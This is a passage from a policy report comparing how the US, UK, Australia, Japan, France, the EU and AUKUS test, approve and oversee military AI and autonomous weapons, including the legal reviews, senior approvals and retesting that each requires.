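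The directive does not set a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a numerical threshold.

### Legal review and senior review

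If the drone needs senior approval, lawyers review it twice. The first review is preliminary and comes before formal development, which is roughly when the department commits to building the weapon. The second is a full review before fielding. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Semi-autonomous weapons also need a legal review.

The senior review also has two stages. Before formal development, the drone needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. At this stage they mostly examine plans, including the test plan. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials review the test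 results. They must also confirm that someone will monitor the drone in service and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The evidence must be proportionate to the harm an unintended attack could do.

An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. Both stages start again if the drone's algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially and the result goes beyond what the officials approved.

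Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers

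The attack drone needs the review because of its second mode. Without that mode, it would fall into the first group, even with the same model, camera and explosive. Programme offices should document why they think a weapon is exempt. They can ask a working group of officials for advice, but the directive does not require them to.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test a weapon and review its legality, so on a plain reading those duties still apply. A later law, Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, deals with notifying Congress of these waivers.

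The senior review's practical effect is hard to judge. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The directive was about ten years old by then. The services may have had no weapons ready that needed the review, or they may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

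The department has since become less forthcoming. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, and Breaking Defense contrasted similar answers with a clear statement from 2019. So outsiders cannot tell whether the three officials have ever rejected a weapon.

### Who judges the evidence

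Everyone who judges the drone works for the Department of Defense. They are independent mainly because they are separate from the office that wants to buy it.

| Stage | Who judges | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The programme's government test team, with the research and engineering under secretary overseeing | The programme office, in the team's case |
| Operational testing | The test agency of the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps | The leaders of that service |
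| Oversight of operational testing | The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | The secretary of defense, with reports to Congress |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Their service or the department's general counsel |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The secretary of defense |

The operational test director is the most independent of these officials. Congress created the post in 1983, partly because it doubted that the services would test their own weapons hard enough. The Senate confirms the director, and by law a major programme cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. For autonomous weapons, the director also oversees the standards for realistic testing and for collecting data after the weapons are fielded.

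In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found redundant functions, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Cutting 48 salaries would save far less than that, so most of the saving presumably comes from contractors and other spending.

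With 46 people instead of 94, the office can read fewer test plans closely, and it has more to read because each substantial change to an AI model can call for new tests. The cut did not change the office's duties under Directive 3000.09. The argument for the cut is that the office mainly checks tests that the services run, and the services still have to run them. The cut's effect on AI testing is hard to measure from outside because the plans and many of the results are secret.

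Cheap drones may have been outside this office's oversight even before the cuts. It approves operational test plans for major programmes and others specifically placed under its oversight. A small drone that costs little to develop could fall into neither group, and the Army would then be its buyer, user and main judge.

### What the software rules leave out

Much military AI is bought as software. The Pentagon has a separate route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, which lets programmes release new versions quickly instead of waiting for one finished product. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) asked whether the pathway's rules give programme offices clear enough guidance on AI.

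They invented two programmes and took both through the planning phase on paper. One was an AI system that combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights, included to show whether the rules were vague in general or only for AI.

Lugo and Davis looked at five tasks, and rated the guidance for each as explicit, partial or absent. For the flight planner, they found the existing rules generally sufficient. For the targeting system, they rated the guidance on TEVV explicit and the other four partial:

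| Task | Rating | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | How to record where training data came from and check its labels |
| TEVV | Explicit | Little, if the office finds and uses the supplementary guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its exact data, model and settings |
| Updates after fielding | Partial | How much performance must fall before someone retrains or reapproves the model |
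| Human oversight | Partial | Which document or review confirms that an operator can really override the system |

The good mark for TEVV depends on programme offices following supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, because the main testing rules contain little about systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. An office that overlooks this guidance may test a model as though it were ordinary software.

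If the system recommends a bus as a target, the gap in traceability may leave investigators unable to tell whether the cause was a hacked program, poisoned training data or a tampered model. The gap on updates could let an office treat a retrained model as a routine software release and skip the checks the model needs.

The study analyses written rules and has no data on how real programmes behave. One person assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. An experienced office could also fill many of the gaps itself. Lugo and Davis do not list Directive 3000.09 among their principal documents. Where a targeting system counts as part of a weapon, the directive would fill some of the gap on human oversight, since it requires clear procedures for switching functions off. Their list dates from November 2025, just before the policy began to change.

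### The January strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test a model for more than a few uses. He also named test and evaluation among the "blockers" to faster adoption, and provided for a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Much of the process described above rests on department policy, so the board could waive it.

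The strategy would also require vendors to let the department put their models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a contract that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The company refused to drop those limits. In February and March the Pentagon took action against it, including designating it a supply-chain risk, and turned to other vendors.

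In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz treat this dispute as the background to the rules that followed. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency, separates two questions in the dispute, who controls a system once the military has it and who decides what the military may lawfully do with it.

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on. A company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies can lose its contracts. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation.

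The clause covers what a vendor is able to do, so a company could violate it without ever switching anything off. To check compliance, the government would have to inspect where the model runs and how updates reach it. NATO, by contrast, has so far given the public only Palantir's assurance that the Maven system has no kill switch. The US clause does not restrain the US government, which matters to allies who buy American systems.

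The clause helps assurance because it is meant to stop a vendor from quietly replacing the model that the testers evaluated. However, a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault has to wait for permission before fixing it. The clause also leaves open who decides which uses are acceptable. Anthropic had in effect limited its model's operating conditions by refusing certain uses, and the department wants to make that decision itself.

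### What NSPM-11 does to testing

The memorandum still demands "rigorous" measures, including TEVV, to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. AI must also be robust, maintaining its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, that is a stricter requirement than NATO's reliability principle, which covers only the defined use. But the memorandum doesn't set a threshold either, and most of the listed properties concern security more than accuracy.

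Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the new Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The department had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard TEVV methods to two White House officials. Lugo and Davis describe good practice staying inside one programme office, a problem that shared methods would help with. The plan also includes a test range for national security AI, which depends on funding from Congress.

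Neither document seems to have been published. This suggests that the directive is delayed, since the department published the 2023 version, although it could have issued a new one without publishing it. It is weaker evidence of a delay for the TEVV methods, because the order allows for classified versions and for publication only "where appropriate", so the department may have submitted them on time.

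The department also plans to create a headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and start work by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The deadlines Vincent lists cover the command's leader, careers in robotics and its powers to buy equipment, but not testing or the new directive. If the command can buy its own equipment, someone will have to decide who tests it.

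### Fewer safeguards or less delay?

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy and civil-liberties group EPIC criticizes NSPM-11 for having no framework like the one that came with President Joe Biden's memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced. That framework banned some uses of AI, named high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and listed minimum practices for managing risk. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

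Nguyen reads the same document as requiring both speed and safeguards. Under Biden, the most advanced models went to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing. Trump's approach moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Horowitz sees more continuity than change and thinks it makes sense to update Directive 3000.09 because the technology moves so fast, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy on responsible AI. He led the directive's 2023 revision, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge of it.

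Nguyen and Horowitz have a good case on the wording alone, because testing is still required and the 2023 directive stays in force until the department replaces it. EPIC's complaint is mainly about rights and privacy, and it shows little about how well the Army would test a drone. But minimum practices let outsiders check a general promise, and Trump removed them before any replacement was public. Moving tests in-house could make them stricter, since agencies can use secret data and realistic missions. It also leaves fewer people outside the chain of command to judge the results, a year after the department halved its most independent test office.

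The missing documents could settle much of this disagreement. A new directive would support the more favorable reading if it kept the senior review and added rules for retrained models, but it would support EPIC's reading if it widened the exemptions. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach.

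### Congress's proposals

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to put some of these rules into law, where neither a department board nor a new directive could remove them. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons. It would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or from planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. The department would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

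Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*), but the bill does not define human judgment. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not amount to control when AI leaves little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a rule required only confirmation, a soldier who had four seconds to confirm a tank would still satisfy it.

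The reporting duties look more useful for assurance, because they would send test evidence to people outside the Pentagon. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Congress had already ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Congress was still working on the new bill in early December 2026.

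## Assurance rules in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and Europe

The American Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, while the United Kingdom and Australia have written policies for almost all the AI their armed forces use, including software for personnel departments. Each policy binds the staff of the ministry that issued it. In May 2025 the European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states cooperate on defence, published a white paper that covers similar topics but is only advisory. The table compares all three with the directive.

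| Rules and status | What counts | Evidence required | Who judges it | Who accepts the remaining risk | What triggers retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Directive 3000.09 (binding) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI | Realistic tests and a legal review | The department's own testers and lawyers | Three senior officials, for weapons that need the senior review | Any change needs "appropriate" testing, and a substantial one can restart the senior review |
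| United Kingdom: JSP 936, Part 1 (binding) | Machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, especially if they learn from data | Tests across the operating conditions, in proportion to the risk | The "risk owners", using results from test teams | An official whose rank depends on the risk rating, or a minister | Any update to the AI, or a substantive change to the system that hosts it |
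| Australia: 2026 policy settings (binding) | Machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs | "Robust" test and evaluation, in proportion to the risk, and a legal review of weapons | Not specified | The officer accountable for the current stage | Not specified |
| European Defence Agency: white paper (advisory) | As in Australia, but without software that only follows rules written by people | A risk assessment before the design is fixed, then measurements of chosen properties | Testers and, where applicable, certification authorities | Usually the military user, who takes the risk over from the supplier | Updates to the model, through a faster process that nobody has designed yet |

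### What each country calls AI

The extra checks apply only to systems that count as AI, and definitions of AI differ. The British directive's chart of typical AI techniques includes linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and expert systems, which follow rules written by people. A program that assigns trucks to supply runs using rules written by logistics officers works like an expert system, but the European definition excludes it. An EU army could therefore give a British unit the program with ordinary software documentation, and the British unit might have to treat it as AI.

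The British directive excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools, and leaves borderline cases to staff judgement. The American directive, by contrast, can cover a crude homing weapon that uses no machine learning.

### The British directive and its risk ratings

Britain's main rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Part 1 separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and only the first is compulsory. The cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a compulsory requirement has to understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

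The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. No newer version appears to be public.

Part 2 contains the guidance, including the toolkit for assessing ethical risk. It is not currently available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams that develop AI with the ministry. Outsiders can therefore read that every use of AI needs a risk rating, but not how a team should determine it.

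The rating combines the severity and likelihood of a bad outcome, and it determines who must approve the project. The service or agency running the project approves those with minor or moderate risks. Projects with major risks go to a ministry-wide body, such as the investment committee. Those with severe or critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Teams must assess the risk at the start of a project and again whenever a material change affects it.

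The approval level depends on the *residual* risk, which is the risk that would remain if the planned safeguards worked as intended. Suppose the British Army wants a model that finds tanks, and the model mistakes one bus in fifty for a tank. Without safeguards, that might be a severe risk. The team adds an officer to check every picture and estimates that the officer will catch nearly all the errors. The rating drops to moderate, so the Army, which is also the customer, makes the decision instead of the second permanent secretary.

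Counting safeguards is reasonable if the officer catches the errors, since ignoring them would send far too many projects to the highest level for approval. But it gives a project team a reason to be optimistic about its safeguards. An officer who has approved two hundred correct pictures in a row may barely look at the next one. The directive partly guards against this optimism by requiring senior leaders to keep evidence for their risk decisions and take advice from qualified people. A trial in which testers slip wrong pictures into the officer's queue would provide better evidence than an estimate.

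The directive's stricter provisions require staff to take a system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The ministry must not adopt AI where the assurance process leaves too much uncertainty.

### The responsible officers

Each large part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), seventeen organisations had one by October 2025, including the Army, the Royal Navy and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker the ministry owns.

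These officers make sure that their organisation has suitable processes, training and routes for raising problems, but they do not test or certify anything. Every year each organisation must send the second permanent secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from one organisation to another, such as from a laboratory to the Army, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

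If a tank-finding model leads to a strike on a bus, the Army's responsible officer is accountable for whether the Army had a working process, while other people are accountable for whether the model performed well enough. This division is sensible because the Army is too large for any one general to check every model. However, an ally can learn little about a particular model's error rate from a responsible officer's signed statement.

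The requirement for independent ethics checks is weaker than the officers' duties. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, "should" have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance. The ethics manager may hold another job on the same project if they can show competence and independence.

### From test data to a safety case

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, a team seeking approval for a model must first define its operating conditions, then set performance targets for those conditions and show that the model meets them. The level of confidence required depends on the risk of failure. The ministry chose not to provide a scale of dependability, so the directive has no thresholds such as "fewer than one error in a hundred". The people who own the risk decide how much evidence is enough.

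Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the team may be able to argue that the AI is at least as good overall as what it replaces. For example, an AI route planner should fail no more often than the staff officer who used to plan the routes. The team then doesn't have to invent an acceptable failure rate, but someone must have measured how often the officer failed. An army may have no record of human error rates, such as how often its own soldiers mistake buses for tanks.

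The rules on data are more exact. A team must keep separate data sets for training the model, for the developers to check their progress, and for a separate team to verify the result. Where possible, the verification set should come from a separate collection effort. It should also include cases on and beyond the edge of the operating conditions, such as the last minutes of dusk for a model approved for daylight. The team must show that the model behaves safely when it gets inputs from outside those conditions, which is demanding because someone has to choose which of the endless possible inputs to test.

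The ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model in understandable terms. It relies on testing instead, and focuses on overall performance and risk.

The results then go into a *safety case*, which is an assurance case for the claim that a system is safe enough for a given use and environment. Under JSP 936, the team must add the hazards that the AI creates to the wider system's safety case, but does not need a separate one for the AI. An armed drone's safety case, for example, already has to cover its battery, motor and explosive. The hazards belong together because the danger often comes from how the AI and the rest of the system combine. A model that loses track of its target for two seconds is harmless in a surveillance drone but may be lethal in an armed drone that is already diving. The ministry's software safety standard is less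 complete because machine learning is the only kind of AI it addresses.

### Retesting and foreign AI

JSP 936 is clearer about updates than the American directive. It requires a team that updates a model, for instance by training it on new data, to test the old behaviour as well as the new. This is because a model can lose an old skill while learning another, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If the Army retrains its model on pictures of tanks in snow, the model may get worse at finding tanks in brown fields, and a test that used only snow pictures would miss this.

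A new processor or operating system can also trigger a fresh demonstration, even if the model stays the same. In service, staff must monitor the model's performance and its surroundings "at an appropriate rate", which the directive leaves them to decide.

When the UK uses foreign AI or related data, the responsible officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The rules on foreign AI describe shared AI as either the component itself or its outputs. If the UK is state B in the artillery case, they seem to cover the coordinates sent by state A's drone, even though no British unit handles the model. A gun crew cannot read an assurance file before each shot, so someone would have to decide before the operation whether the coordinates meet British policy.

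Sharing British AI with a partner is easier. The officer who passes it on "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The directive does not specify how much of another country's test evidence a British officer may accept. In 2024 the ministry described ethical and technical interoperability with its partners as a "live discussion".

In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed that AI bought from outside suppliers must give the same level of assurance as AI developed inside the ministry. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's own team may have to provide what is missing.

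### How far Britain has got

The responsible officers submitted their first yearly statements in 2025. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded from them that its implementation of responsible AI was "at a formative stage". Every statement listed a shortage of suitably qualified staff as a challenge, and the ministry called it the most significant one. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but turning the policy into instructions for particular uses was an "ongoing task".

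The ministry also found that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This favourable self-assessment is hard to check because the ministry published a summary of the statements but no test results. The finding of a staff shortage is probably sound, since the ministry had little reason to exaggerate it. The shortage matters for safety because a rule that a separate team must verify the model does little good without enough staff to form that team.

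Outside reviewers see similar gaps. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in a 2026 report and identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people interact with AI. They found the directive a useful foundation that still needs better methods and guidance, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, and that the duty to monitor models and assure them again has not yet been written into contracts. If a contract does not oblige the supplier to help with retesting, the Army may have a duty to retest a model it cannot access.

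Some of the missing guidance has begun to appear. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that follows the stages of an AI system's life and indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design, provide evidence for and assure their products.

### Australia

Australia's rules are newer and much shorter. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers the department, the armed forces and the submarine agency. The signals intelligence agency follows its own framework. The policy requires the use of AI to be lawful, to follow five principles, and to have controls in proportion to the risk.

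Australia isn't in NATO, but its reliability principle resembles the alliance's. Australia's principle requires AI to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases" and resist interference.

The Australian policy requires an identifiable official, called the Accountable Officer, to document and accept each AI system's risks, limitations and controls. The role passes to another official as the system moves from purchase to service, and the department must record each handover. In Britain, a more senior person must make the decision when the risk is higher. The Australian policy gives the decision to whoever is responsible for the system at that stage, and has no table that assigns the most dangerous systems to the most senior officials. Other Australian procedures may do that, since the department applies the policy through its existing governance.

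Australia's policy includes test and evaluation among its controls, but it does not describe the tests, set a threshold or list the changes to a system that require new tests. Australia's Defence AI Centre is to develop ways of monitoring compliance. A short policy can cover both a chatbot and a missile without a long list of exceptions, but an ally that wanted to know what an Australian approval proves would have to look at the file for the individual system.

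The legal requirements are firmer. Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop or buy AI for a weapon, so that lawyers can decide whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary. *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) describes these reviews as one layer of control, alongside technical measures such as testing and military measures such as training. Australia has also held three annual workshops where experts from different countries compared their methods of legal review. Governments can compare methods more easily than results because they can explain how their lawyers work without revealing what a weapon can do.

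### Canada, Japan and France

Canada published a defence AI strategy in 2024. It aims to make the defence department and the armed forces "AI-enabled" by 2030 and treats ethics, safety and trust as one of five lines of work. The strategy could lead to test rules, but it does not specify how many pictures a tester should use or who may approve the result. As a NATO member, Canada has accepted the alliance's six principles, and as a party to Additional Protocol I it must review new weapons.

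In June 2025 Japan's defence ministry issued more detailed guidelines, which cover AI in the research and development of defence equipment. They classify projects as higher or lower risk by how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. A missile that uses AI to pick its target would be higher risk, while a program that predicts when an engine needs repair would be lower risk. Higher-risk projects face a technical review as well as a legal and policy review meant to stop Japan from developing weapons that kill without human involvement.

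The British rating starts from the harm an AI system could cause with safeguards in place, while Japan's starts from what the AI controls. Japan's approach makes it harder for an optimistic project team to justify the lower category, but it can underrate software that does serious harm without controlling a weapon. For example, an AI system that summarises intelligence could omit a report that a building is a school, and the summary might then lead to an attack on it. Because Japan's guidelines concern research and development, it is less clear how they would apply to a finished system bought from an ally.

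France wants to be able to audit the algorithms and training data of the AI it uses. Such an audit could reveal problems that test results miss. In the artillery case, a test report might show that state A's model made no errors in 299 pictures. An auditor who looked through the training data could notice that every training picture came from dry farmland in summer, and then ask for a test in snow. Auditing the model itself would reveal less, because its parameters are hard to interpret.

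An audit right can be difficult to obtain because a supplier may see its training data as its most valuable secret, and a foreign government may have classified the pictures. Britain asks for less than an audit right in JSP 936, under which contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms.

France also has non-binding advice on autonomy, issued by the defence ministry's ethics committee in 2021. It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts weapons with some autonomous functions, provided they stay under human command. France has also worked with Germany and Spain on a future combat aircraft system, FCAS. According to the European Defence Agency, a white paper on the use of AI in FCAS covers human oversight, transparency and accountability. If the three countries fly the same aircraft, they will have to agree on much more, including who tests updates.

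### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed general law on AI in Europe. It exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence, or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. The Act therefore gives EU members no common minimum safety standard for military AI.

The word "exclusively" matters for *dual-use* products, which have both civilian and military uses. The Act does not apply if a French company sells an image-recognition model only to the army. But the company has to comply if it also sells the model to the border police, because the Act covers that use. The army can still use the model for military purposes without following the Act. The company's obligations for the police sale depend on how risky the Act considers the police's use.

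The same product can also move into or out of the Act's scope when its use changes. If an army puts a commercial model made for farmers in a drone that looks for tanks, the Act does not cover that military use. If the army then lends the drone to a civilian rescue service after a flood, the Act can cover the rescue work, and the rescue service must ensure compliance.

The main benefit for assurance is that a company can show an army the same file on its data and risks that it prepared for civilian customers. But the tests in that file cover civilian conditions. A model that finds cars in a flood, for example, has probably never been tested on drivers who are trying to hide. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, JSP 936 requires staff to identify how the military conditions differ and test for any drop in performance.

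The European Defence Agency has not yet worked out how military systems can comply with both civilian and defence rules. Its white paper covers this in five short notes, two of which are questions.

### The European Defence Agency's white paper

A working group made up mainly of volunteers wrote the paper and describes it as "food for thought". Most of the named authors work for universities or for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA, and a few work for the Italian and Romanian defence ministries. The companies know how to build and test military equipment, but they would also have to pass any tests that grew out of the paper, which is a reason for governments to set the pass marks themselves.

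The paper proposes that buyers assess the risks of the AI before the critical design review, when engineers can still change the design cheaply. Buyers would link each risk to one or more of 45 properties, such as accuracy, robustness and traceability, each of which should have a measurement. For example, a buyer who fears that fog will hide tanks could choose robustness, measure how many tanks the model misses in fog, and check whether the number falls after the design changes. Some properties, such as responsibility and sovereignty, are much harder to measure. The list also has separate entries for reliability, dependability, robustness and resilience, which overlap.

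#### Testing the model twice

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. They work down one side from requirements to detailed design and up the other through tests of ever larger parts. The white paper adopts a W, which comes from work on civil aviation and adds a second round of building and testing.

In the first half, engineers work on the developers' own computers. They define what the AI must do and in what conditions, prepare the data, then train and test the model. In the second half, they work on the equipment that will be deployed. They adapt the model to the drone's processor, test the software and hardware items there, then combine them and test again.

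The second round is useful because a drone's processor is usually much weaker than the computers in a data centre. Engineers may have to shrink the model by removing some of its numbers or storing them less precisely, and the smaller model can give different answers from the original. A state that receives another state's test report should therefore check which of the two models it covers.

#### Updates overnight

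The paper expresses doubt that this full cycle can keep up with a war. In the paper's example, the enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and a fighter aircraft's model no longer recognises them. The air force wants to retrain the model before the next mission. The paper calls for "incremental qualification", a shorter approval process for frequent updates, but acknowledges that someone still has to invent it.

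Computers can run a test overnight, but pictures of the new camouflage may be scarce. If a reconnaissance flight brings back 30 and engineers use 20 to train the model, they have ten left for testing. If the model finds the battery in all ten, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 26% of such batteries. With 299 pictures, the same calculation gives 1%. Commanders may reasonably accept the much weaker evidence, since the old model might miss nearly all of these batteries, but an ally who relied on the new model the next morning would need to know that they had.

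One proposal is to make up for having less evidence before a mission by checking the system more during it, which is called runtime assurance. The system monitors its own behaviour and surroundings, and switches to a backup or does less when it detects a problem. This would help more with sudden fog, which software can detect, than with good camouflage, because when the model detects only bushes, there is no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

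The paper is inconsistent about deception. It dismisses painting tanks pink as a "very remote concern" while AI still struggles with basics such as driving cross-country without satellite navigation. But it also argues for a new approval process by using the example of the camouflaged batteries, which is a case of deception. The American directive is stricter on this point because it requires tests against an enemy who adapts.

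#### Which standards exist

The paper also surveyed civilian standards for trustworthy AI. Most are general rather than industry-specific, and many were unfinished. Terminology, guidance and lists of desirable characteristics seemed well covered, although military users would still have to adapt them. Most of the work was limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A planned aviation standard will at first cover only supervised models that finish training before they enter service.

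The survey found no adequate standards for training a model on very little data or for approving frequent updates, both common military problems. NATO's working groups, which must look for outside standards first, would find many for definitions and management procedures. The allies would probably have to write their own standard for overnight retraining.

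## What AUKUS and bilateral agreements share, and what they leave national

Under AUKUS, scientists from Australia, Britain and the United States retrained models on drones in mid-flight, two years before European experts asked in their white paper how anyone could approve a model retrained overnight. Pillar I of the partnership is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomous vehicles.

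### The first trials

In the first AI trial, held in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England, the three countries flew a surveillance mission with drones that carried jointly developed AI. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that the teams achieved two world firsts by moving AI models between the three nations' drones and retraining models while the aircraft were flying.

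Moving a model to a foreign drone is difficult because the drone's computer must be able to run it, the camera must supply pictures in the format it requires, and the operator's screen must display its output. A successful swap is therefore good evidence of technical interoperability. But the department published no error rates, number of flights or list of conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model worked as well on a foreign drone as on the one it was developed for, or whether the retrained models were better than the ones they replaced.

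The next trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments), was closer to a safety test. It took place in late 2023 at the Cultana training area in South Australia. Britain and the United States supplied robotic ground vehicles, some of them standing in for self-driving missile launchers. Australia provided the attacks, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) describes as electronic warfare, electro-optical attacks and interference with navigation. The vehicles carried no weapons. They ran many missions, such as scouting a route, according to the UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*.

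Having one country attack another's vehicles is a good test design, because the attackers have less reason to go easy on a system they did not build. It also resembles the testing against an adaptive enemy that the American Directive 3000.09 requires. The stated aim was to find and fix weaknesses, but neither government published how many missions the vehicles finished, how far they strayed when they lost satellite navigation, or which weaknesses the engineers fixed.

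The governments have good reason to keep the test results secret, since a list of the attacks that worked would be useful to an enemy. Secret results could still support common assurance if all three AUKUS governments had access to the same results and used them when deciding what to field, but none has said publicly that it did.

In February and March 2024 the partners took their drones to Project Convergence, a multinational experiment led by the US Army. Savage and Majumdar, in *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*, report that several uncrewed aircraft from each country flew in the same airspace. A joint team on the ground retrained models and loaded them onto the drones, which helped human operators find targets. The trial was part of the Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT) series. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time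 AI trials* says the drones let an operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets, but the Australian Department of Defence (2024) specified that the strikes were simulated.

The British announcement called the trial successful and credited AI with reducing the time it takes to identify targets, but it gave no pass mark and no times with or without AI. Faster identification can also be less accurate if the system identifies targets on weaker evidence.

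One benefit of the trial, pooled training data, bears on safety. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. A model trained on data from Australian scrub and English woods should work in more places than one trained only on data from American ranges. Pooling also carries a risk, because if one country labels a type of lorry wrongly, the mistake can end up in the models of all three.

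The British list of participants suggests that the event was more likely an experiment than an approval test. The list, which may be incomplete, includes research laboratories, technology centres and the Pentagon's AI office, but neither the American operational test director nor any of the service agencies that run operational tests. According to the announcement, the technology would go onto "national platforms" only once proven. Presumably each country will decide for itself what counts as proof.

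### Why a successful swap is weak evidence of safety

If each of the three countries brings one model and one type of drone, there are nine pairings, and in six of them the model and the drone come from different countries. Because cameras and processors differ, a test of one pairing is only weak evidence about another.

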